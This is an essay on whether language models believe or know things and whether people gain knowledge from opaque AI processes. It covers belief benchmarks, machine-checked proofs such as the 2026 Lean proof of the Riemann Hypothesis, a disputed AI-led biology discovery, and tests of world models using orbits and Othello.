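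The survey also asked whether language models know things. Of the philosophers, 11% said that existing models do and 54% said they don't, compared with 34% and 31% of the computer scientists. More people in both groups, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists, thought that models could know things in theory. The respondents were judging the models of 2024. There were only about 50 philosophers and 40 computer scientists, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two professions is too large to dismiss because of the small samples.

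### What would count as a model believing something

A single right answer is weak evidence of belief, because the model might answer differently if the question were reworded. Fierro and colleagues mention a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but continues "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. It would be odd to say that such a model believes Berlin is the capital.

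People also draw conclusions from what they believe. Someone who believes the Earth is round expects a plane that keeps flying west to return to where it started. In a proposal that Krzanowski and Lipińska discuss, Kassner and colleagues combine the two tests, so that a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms the claim, its paraphrases and its implications. A current model would very probably pass this combined test on the claim that the Earth is round, though perhaps not on an obscure fact that appeared only once in its training text.

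Other researchers look for belief inside the network. They record its internal activity while it processes true and false statements, then train a simple classifier to distinguish them using only that activity. According to Krzanowski and Lipińska, Herrmann and Levinstein would count what the classifier finds as belief only if it is accurate, logically coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model uses it to produce its output. The last condition matters because a classifier can pick up information that the network never uses. The classifier may also detect what people usually say instead of what is true. These are the same for the Earth's shape, so a better test would use popular errors, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains.

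*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether an observer who attributes beliefs to a model can predict what it will do in new circumstances. This approach suits interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The paper found that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models. So if a capable model says it is nearly certain that the Earth is round, its choices are likely to fit that statement.

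Krzanowski and Lipińska would not accept any of this as evidence of belief. They argue that believing something means taking it to be true, which is a mental state, and that machines have no mental states. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also holds that language models lack beliefs. But the two sides disagree about whether machines have mental states, so an argument that assumes they have none can't settle the question. Interpretationists think a system that behaves in the right way already has the mental state. People who think only conscious beings can have beliefs will consider all the tests irrelevant, since none of them tests for consciousness. They need to explain why someone in dreamless sleep still believes the Earth is round, but they can reply that the sleeper will be conscious again after waking.

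A more specific objection is that a model will argue that the Earth is flat if a user asks it to play a flat-earther. An actor can do that too, but the person playing the role has his own view. In a model, the best candidate for that person is the character that developers train it to present by default, which says that the Earth is round and returns to saying so when the role-play ends. If belief is a matter of what a system reliably does, that is probably enough for the model to believe that the Earth is round. If belief requires consciousness, we don't know whether the model believes it, because nobody has established whether the model is conscious.

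### Recognising what other people believe

Researchers have also tested whether models grasp what belief is, which is different from having beliefs. G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences of this kind, made from 200 claims. Overall, the models accepted them more often than contradictions and less often than coherent sentences, as people do. When the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning mode on and 40 with it off.

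The models therefore distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it out. But the beliefs they attributed to a speaker often didn't match what they themselves would say in that speaker's situation, and some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences instead of working out what the speaker must believe. This is evidence that the models don't understand the concept of belief, but it hardly shows that they have no beliefs, since small children have beliefs before they understand the concept.

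An earlier study, *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), tested 15 models on 13,000 questions. In some of these, a user states a belief, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and then asks whether he holds it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. Models got 92.1% of these questions right when the belief was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief belonged to a third person, they got 80.7% right.

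The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. With third-person beliefs, accuracy dropped by only 1.6% for the newer models, compared with 15.5% for the older ones. The size of the problem also varied widely between models. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from over 90% to 14.4% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

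In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, described the typical mistake. A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains and asks what fraction he believes they use. Instead of answering, the model explains that the idea is a myth. Zou takes this to show that models lack a consistent picture of the user. But the newer models hardly ever made the mistake when asked what a third person, such as James or Mary, believed, so they could evidently distinguish a false belief from the facts. More likely, training had made them so ready to correct users that they did it even when the user had asked something else.

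These results are now mainly of historical interest. In June 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard still covered only the study's 24 models, and the ones it names, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reran a different test on newer models. In that test, a model has to work out who in a conversation has access to a piece of information. The post's title suggests that tracking beliefs remains a weakness, but the post doesn't address whether models still refuse to acknowledge a user's false belief.

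### A separate kind of knowledge for machines

Krzanowski and Lipińska coin the term "knowledgeS", with the S standing for "simulated", for what a language model has when it produces organised and useful text. They call it a different kind of knowledge, not a lesser one. KnowledgeS consists of statistical patterns in what people have written. It connects with the world only through those people, and it rests on statistical inference instead of reasons. On this account, a schoolgirl knows that the Earth is round, while the model has knowledgeS that it is.

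*Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) claims that the compressed representations inside a model are a form of knowledge, even if they aren't justified true belief. Because belief seems to require a conscious observer, the paper suggests replacing it with "likelihood of truth", which does not require one.

The obvious objection is that changing the definition concedes the point. If a school decides that standing in the shallow end counts as swimming, its pupils still can't swim. Similarly, a model that knows things only in a sense introduced so that models would qualify doesn't know them in the original sense. Krzanowski and Lipińska can accept this, since they use the new word to deny that models know things as people do. They even doubt that redefining belief and justification to fit machines would accomplish anything. The objection is more serious for *Epistemology in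 the Age of Large Language Models*, which drops the condition that models are most likely to fail and keeps the word "knowledge".

The objection that people are redefining knowledge to suit machines fails if a model satisfies a definition that philosophers adopted for other reasons. Goldman, for example, developed reliabilism to explain how perception and memory give people knowledge, long before anybody had built a language model. Researchers disagree about whether machines need their own definition. In the survey by Fierro and colleagues, 33% of philosophers thought knowledge should have different definitions for humans and non-humans, and 30% thought it should have the same one. Among computer scientists, 44% favoured different definitions and 34% favoured the same one.

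*The Polite Liar* avoids the dispute by assessing a model's output without attributing any mental state to the model. If a model's reply to a customer includes the claim that a package will arrive on Tuesday, and the model has no access to the tracking data, the claim is unjustified whether or not the model believes anything. A judge can apply the same standard to a model's statement that the nineteen-year-old missed only one hearing, by asking whether the model had the court's records when it produced that statement.

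## Can people gain knowledge from a process they cannot follow?

Nobody thinks a sailor is careless to believe the position her satellite receiver gives, even though she hasn't followed the steps that produced it. Engineers understand how the receiver works. But when a language model answers a hard question, nobody can trace its steps well enough to tell whether the answer is right, so a person who believes it needs some other justification.

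The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of creature she is, she could never know them all. The PSA is opaque to a judge who has never seen the points table, but reading the table would fix that. A company can also make a process opaque by keeping it secret. A large network is opaque even to developers who can print out every number in it, because they don't know which numbers matter to a given answer. Researchers may yet find shorter descriptions of what such networks do, so it is unclear whether the networks are opaque essentially or only for now.

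### Instruments and speakers

One way to justify belief in an opaque system's output is to treat the system as an instrument. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this approach in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) by applying Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations, and called it computational reliabilism. Grounds for thinking a simulation is reliable can include tests against known solutions and measurements, checks that the results hold under small changes in the assumptions, the track record of earlier simulations, and expert opinion. A county gathers this kind of evidence when it checks its PSA scores against which defendants later returned to court.

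A track record supports belief only about questions like the ones that produced it. If a model has solved nine out of ten textbook problems, that is weak evidence about how it will do on a problem nobody has been able to solve for a century. People can build up a record only if they have some other way to find out the truth in at least some cases. Galileo's contemporaries could read an inscription on a distant building through his telescope and then walk over to see if it was there, but they couldn't check its view of Jupiter this way. Optics eventually helped justify trusting the telescope on Jupiter, because people came to understand how lenses work and saw no reason for them to work differently on light from a planet. If nobody knows how a system gets its answers, this sort of argument isn't available, and users have to guess which new questions are enough like the old ones.

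Another way to gain knowledge from such a process is to treat the system as a speaker and take its word. Most of what anyone knows about history came from other people's testimony, but philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to accept testimony. David Hume thought that hearers need evidence that a speaker is reliable, just as they would for an instrument. Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that is presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to be right. Richard Moran compares telling someone something to making a promise, because the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she says.

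Language models are a problem for Burge's account because they can produce intelligible text whether or not it is true. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, call such output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard for its truth. The label fits current models less well, because developers also train them on problems where a program checks the answer. Still, readers can't use fluency to tell a model's sound arguments from its unsound ones. On Moran's account, a model isn't a speaker unless it can take responsibility for what it tells people.

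A human expert's word also has backing that a model's may lack. A patient can't follow her cardiologist's reasoning, but other cardiologists can, and some of them would object if it were nonsense. If nobody can follow a system's reasoning, nobody can raise that kind of objection, and a careful user still has to ask about the system's record.

Mathematics is the hardest case for both approaches, because mathematicians traditionally accept a theorem only when somebody has followed its proof. They aren't supposed to accept it just because its source is honest or has a good record.

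### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. They argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of those maps has the fewest regions. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of 1,482 arrangements of regions. They also showed that each arrangement can be replaced with something smaller, and that a four-colouring of the resulting map can then be adapted to the original. The resulting map must have a four-colouring because it is smaller than the smallest map that needs five colours. So the original map needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

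A computer checked the 1,482 arrangements. The borders of the hardest ones have nearly 200,000 possible colourings each, and the proof has to deal with all of them.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof, in the traditional sense, is something a mathematician can survey, which means taking it in and verifying it as a whole.
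2. No mathematician has surveyed the computer's part of this argument, and probably none ever will.
3. Mathematicians therefore accept that part because they trust a computer, much as physicists trust an experiment.
4. So either the theorem has no proof, or mathematicians have changed what they mean by "proof".

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that long traditional proofs also depend on trust, because readers assume that the people who did the calculations did them correctly. Mathematicians also accept proofs that the first premise would exclude. One is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and nobody has surveyed it as a whole. Even its contributors expect it to contain errors, though they think experts could easily repair them.

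In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge answered a different part of the argument, Tymoczko's conclusion that people know the four-colour theorem only from observing what a machine did. Knowledge is a priori if its justification doesn't depend on observation, as many philosophers think is true of arithmetic. Burge distinguished what makes knowledge possible from what justifies it. A student needs eyesight to read a proof in Euclid, but her eyesight isn't evidence for the theorem. Burge thought this could also hold for someone who reads a computer's output, if she is entitled by default to accept what it presents as true. She could then know the theorem a priori without checking any of the arrangements.

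That entitlement lasts only until somebody raises a specific doubt. The mathematician Thomas Nicely, for example, discovered while working with prime numbers that early Pentium processors made errors in division. Anyone who wonders whether a similar fault affected the four-colour proof has to run the program again on another machine, and so relies on observation. Tymoczko therefore seems right about how mathematicians settle doubts, though Burge may be right about a reader who has none. Both can accept that people know the theorem, but they disagree about what kind of knowledge it is.

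High reliability isn't enough to make something a proof, either. The Miller–Rabin test checks randomly chosen numbers for evidence that a large odd number *n* is not prime. If *n* is not prime, each choice reveals this with probability at least 3/4, so *k* independent choices all fail to reveal it with probability at most (1/4)^*k*. For *k* = 50, that is less than one in 10^30, far below the chance of a mistake in a long published proof. Yet mathematicians don't call a passed test a proof that *n* is prime. Kenny Easwaran's explanation, which Tanswell and Berg discuss, is that a proof must be able to convince an expert who considers only its steps. Someone who reads the record of a Miller–Rabin test also has to trust that the choices were random.

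### What a proof checker guarantees

Doubts about long proofs led some mathematicians to have computers check every step, including those written by people. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were only "99% certain" of it. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check it. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem.

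Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs. One large part of Lean translates what the user wrote, including any shortcuts, into elementary steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel runs the same checks whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

Lean has had bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions one that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in summer 2026, though the report is second-hand and gives no details. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the main protection is that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

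A harder problem is that the kernel checks a proof of the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because the answer has to be a natural number too. A mathematician who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one she intended. Stating the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean also takes care. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere. In the formal version, the function has an arbitrary value at 1, and the hypothesis explicitly excludes that point.

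Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks four questions about any result "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but only someone who understands the problem can answer the first.

### The mathematical results of 2026

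The best answers to Buzzard's questions come from the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists certified both the statement and the proof. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check in which an independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

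Claude's reliability plays almost no part in this justification. Even if Claude's proofs were wrong 999 times in a thousand, mathematicians would have nearly the same reason to believe this one, because the kernels would almost certainly have rejected it if it were faulty. They are trusting an instrument, but one whose workings people understand, unlike the language model's. They can understand the rules for checking each step, even though the proof as a whole is opaque to them because nobody can survey a million and a half declarations.

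OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is less settled. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof, both written and in Lean, that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. At that point nobody had independently verified the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not accepted it.

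In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the code can justify belief in the theorem, but it gives no support to the argument in the paper. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the code works would be studying something else. (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a separate Navier–Stokes paper in November, about a fluid that nothing pushes from outside. That proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when they posted it.)

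Secrecy also made another OpenAI result hard to follow. Its model produced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had convened, accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code fits the problem. They published about a million lines of code, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". Outsiders can check whether the theorem is true but can't yet read the model's explanation.

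On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. It had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

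The record is little help in judging whether any one of the unformalised manuscripts is correct. The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only mistakes that somebody found within days, so the true error rate may be higher. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, so readers can't assume that the model would do as well on a problem of their own.

One of the manuscripts claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows immediately from the Riemann Hypothesis, so mathematicians now know from Alpöge's proof that the claim is true. The manuscript's own argument could still be wrong. Someone who believed the claim in October just because the model produced it would have been right, but possibly by luck.

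### A disputed discovery in biology

Biologists have no tool like Lean to check their findings. They have to study the organism, and it can take years to find out what a molecule does. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system in viruses. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search then narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. An agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one of them. Anthropic suspects that the system could be a new way to edit genes, but its researchers haven't determined what the sequences do, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

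Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre worries that Anthropic may have used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Without seeing the training data, outsiders can't determine whether it included the group's findings.

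The dispute is about who made the discovery. It hardly bears on whether the pattern exists, because any biologist with the sequences can look for it, but it does affect how we should judge Claude's record. If Claude found the system unaided, that is some evidence that it can find others. If it was repeating what Mestre's group had told it, we learn little about how it would do where nobody has looked before. Mestre may also have found the system first without Claude ever seeing his work.

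### What a proof is for

Tanswell and Berg argued in 2025 that a proof from a language model could never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable models became. One of their arguments draws on Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, on which any finite record of use fits more than one rule. Someone who has added correctly in every case so far might be following a rule that agrees with addition up to some enormous number and then always gives 5. Likewise, a model might use the word "continuous" correctly in every proof anyone has read, but have learned a concept that differs from ours in a case nobody has tried. Tanswell and Berg also argue that human checking can't supply the missing justification, because a model's proof is harder to check than a colleague's. They think translating the proof into a formal language can't supply it either.

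The argument from Kripke has some force against proofs in ordinary prose and against formal statements that a model wrote. It has much less force against the Riemann proof, because people wrote the statement and a kernel checked the steps without relying on Claude's concepts. The puzzle also applies to people, whose past use of "continuous" is just as finite. The argument about checking is a fair warning about the unformalised manuscripts, but nobody needed to read the 17 million lines to find out if they contained an error. Defenders of machine proofs can therefore reply that a checked theorem is known. Tanswell and Berg could answer that people who accept the theorem still haven't grasped its proof. That is true, but people can be justified in believing things they don't understand.

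In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had arisen because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. Proofs written by people can also fail to teach others much. In the 1970s Thurston quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon left the field. He didn't think the subject was exhausted, and he partly blamed papers that gave newcomers too little of the background understanding they needed.

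Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician who has worked on Lean for years, noted in *Mathematical Method and Proof* (2006) that mathematicians value new proofs of theorems they already know. Carl Friedrich Gauss, for example, kept finding new proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, even though his first proof had established that it was true. Avigad concluded that people also value proofs for their methods, which a list of formally correct steps may not make clear.

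David Bessis, a mathematician who writes about intuition, believes that what people learn while proving a theorem matters more than the proof. He expects formal mathematics to split into one layer that people can understand and another of correct but unintelligible results, which he calls "Mathslop". Some mathematicians want to resist this. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, a group that campaigns for human mathematics called OpenAI's release of over 700 files at once a display of power rather than scholarship, and asked researchers to stop collaborating with the company.

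The Riemann proof divided mathematicians in much the same way. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Alpöge had admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

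Still, knowing that the Riemann Hypothesis is true is valuable. Many published theorems assume it, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. They can also look for a better explanation without worrying that they are trying to explain something false. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, wrote "Now the work on RH can begin" when he defended Alpöge on roughly these grounds.

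Some of that work has started. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted it. He is also writing an account for human readers with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but does not prove any of them outright.

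## Prediction and understanding

Many mathematicians who accepted the four-colour theorem because a computer had checked its cases still wanted to know why it was true. Scientists can likewise predict something in nature accurately without understanding it. Trained networks often predict very well, and researchers have used tests involving planets, board games and invented laws of physics to try to find out whether the networks also understand what they predict.

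Understanding why something happens means being able to explain it, say what would have happened under different conditions, and apply the same explanation to new problems. The philosopher James Woodward centred his account of explanation on what-if questions in *Making Things Happen* (2003). A feeling of insight, which some people would add to the definition, is a poor guide to understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people became less sure they understood everyday devices, such as zips, after trying to explain how the devices work. Abilities are easier to test than feelings, in people and in machines, and they come in degrees. A separate dispute, made famous by John Searle's Chinese room, is whether defining understanding by abilities leaves out something essential.

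### Kepler and Newton

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out from astronomical records that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He also found that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its orbit should take √(5.2³), or about 11.9 years, which matches the observed time. Kepler's rules predicted orbits accurately, but they didn't explain why planets move this way.

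Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If a planet of mass *m* circles a sun of mass *M* once in time *T*, the sun's pull, *GMm*/*r*², must equal the force needed to keep the planet in its orbit, 4π²*mr*/*T*². Rearranging gives *T*² = (4π²/*GM*)*r*³.

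That is Kepler's rule about times and distances, except that its constant now depends on the sun's mass. We can therefore work out from Newton's law that if the sun were twice as heavy, a planet circling at the Earth's distance would go round in 365/√2, or about 258, days. We couldn't work this out from Kepler's rule, which he based on planets that shared one sun. Newton also applied his law to tides, which look nothing like orbits. He admitted that he couldn't say why masses attract each other, so he understood orbits much better than Kepler did, but not completely.

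### Seeing, acting and imagining otherwise

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, explains in *The Book of Why* (2018, with Dana Mackenzie) why good predictions can leave what-if questions unanswered. He distinguishes seeing (learning about one thing by observing another) from acting (changing something and finding out what follows), and both from imagining what would have happened in a past case if someone had acted differently.

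Suppose a county offers defendants text-message reminders of their court dates, and half of them sign up. Of those who sign up, 90% come back to court, compared with 70% of the others. Perhaps the reminders work, and who signs up is a matter of chance. Or perhaps the reminders do nothing, but organised people are more likely both to sign up and to come back. Someone who knows whether a defendant signed up should make the same prediction about him under either explanation.

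The explanations imply different results if the county signed everyone up. The share of defendants who come back would rise from 80% to 90% if the reminders work, and stay at 80% if they do nothing. Officials can't learn which explanation is right from more records of the same kind, but they can from an experiment in which they sign up a randomly chosen half of defendants and compare them with the rest.

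Even the experiment wouldn't settle whether a particular man who got no reminder and missed his hearing would have come if he had been reminded. Suppose it shows that 70 out of 100 people come back without a reminder and 90 out of 100 with one. If reminders never put anybody off, they would have brought back 20 of the 30 who stayed away, so the chance that this man would have come is two in three. But reminders might instead bring back all 30 and put off 10 of the 70 who would have come anyway. The total would still be 90, but this man would certainly have come. To choose between these possibilities, the county has to know more about how reminders affect people.

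Pearl argued that the learning systems of the time could only do the equivalent of seeing, because they fitted patterns to data. This limits a network trained only on records of what happened, unless its designers build in further assumptions. Language models are less restricted because their training text includes reports of experiments and many explanations of causes, and agents can also run their own experiments.

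### A network that predicted orbits

Researchers who ask whether a network understands its subject often ask whether it has a world model, an internal representation of the states and laws behind the data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that some researchers use the term for whatever lets a system interpret its present situation, and others for whatever lets it generate plausible futures. The team thinks understanding should come first, with prediction as a way to test and refine it.

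Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn the laws Newton used to explain them. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million adjustable numbers. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation in the positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

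Under Newton's laws, the positions, velocities and masses determine the force on each planet. If the network had learned those laws, it should have needed only a little more training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system and trained it to predict the others, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands more simulated systems, and used a program to search for the simple formula that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance.

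When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same forces to learn from, the formula search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the task was possible. This is good evidence that the further-trained network wasn't using Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the network applied a different law in each sample, as Vafa and colleagues say it did. All five samples came from the predictions of one network, and a formula search can easily settle on different formulas when the predictions are bad.

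### Same state, same answer

A network might fail to predict forces for reasons specific to that test, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general one, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is which answers it tends to favor when its examples allow several. Someone who knows Newton's laws, for example, would choose an answer using masses and distances. To find a network's bias, the researchers gave it many small, made-up tasks in which the answer depended only on the true state of the system, and looked at how it extended each one to new cases.

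Their tests on the board game Othello are easier to picture. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a game can be written down as a list of at most 60 moves. Different lists can lead to the same board. The researchers trained networks on 20 million lists of moves, without ever showing them a board. Then they assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, gave a network 100 lists with the right labels, and let it label other lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and measured two things:

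- Same state, same answer: if two lists of moves lead to the same board, the network should give them the same label.
- Different state, different answer: if two lists lead to different boards, the network should not keep giving them the same label.

A network needs to do well on both tests, because one that labelled everything 0 would always give the same board the same answer. On a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformative network and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same answer and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An identical network that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after training on the same small tasks. Yet the game-trained transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time.

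The network was more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. Networks that the researchers trained to reconstruct the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board that allowed the right moves. The networks seem to have learned as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

With much more training data on whether black or white had more discs, the transformer in the same paper was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that started from scratch, so learning to predict moves had helped it with a new question about the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues had also read the board from the internal activity of a similar network. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. So such a network can use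 a representation of the board to predict moves and still fail to rely on it when learning a new task from 100 examples.

### Two replies about the orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network's design had stopped it from learning Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones, so it had to learn from the data which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this. Its internal map showed a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds, which makes it hard to calculate the distances that Newton's law depends on.

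Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a context of 100 observations, the networks predicted well, but they did so by fitting ellipses. The researchers tested this with linear probes, which estimate a quantity by taking a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The probes recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. When the researchers cut the context to two observations, the results reversed, and the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999.

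The reason is in the mathematics. If the observations are close together, the next position is roughly

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time between observations)²

and by Newton's second law the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so to predict accurately it has to work out the acceleration.

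The short context pushes the network towards Newton's method, which makes the result less surprising than it first sounds. The task was also easier than the original one, because every star in this dataset has the same mass, while the masses in Vafa and colleagues' simulations varied by a factor of ten. If the star's mass is unknown, two positions aren't enough to determine the acceleration, so a network with a context of two couldn't have solved the original problem. The networks with the long context, whose method was like Kepler's, predicted better, so an engineer who wanted only accurate orbits would have chosen one of them.

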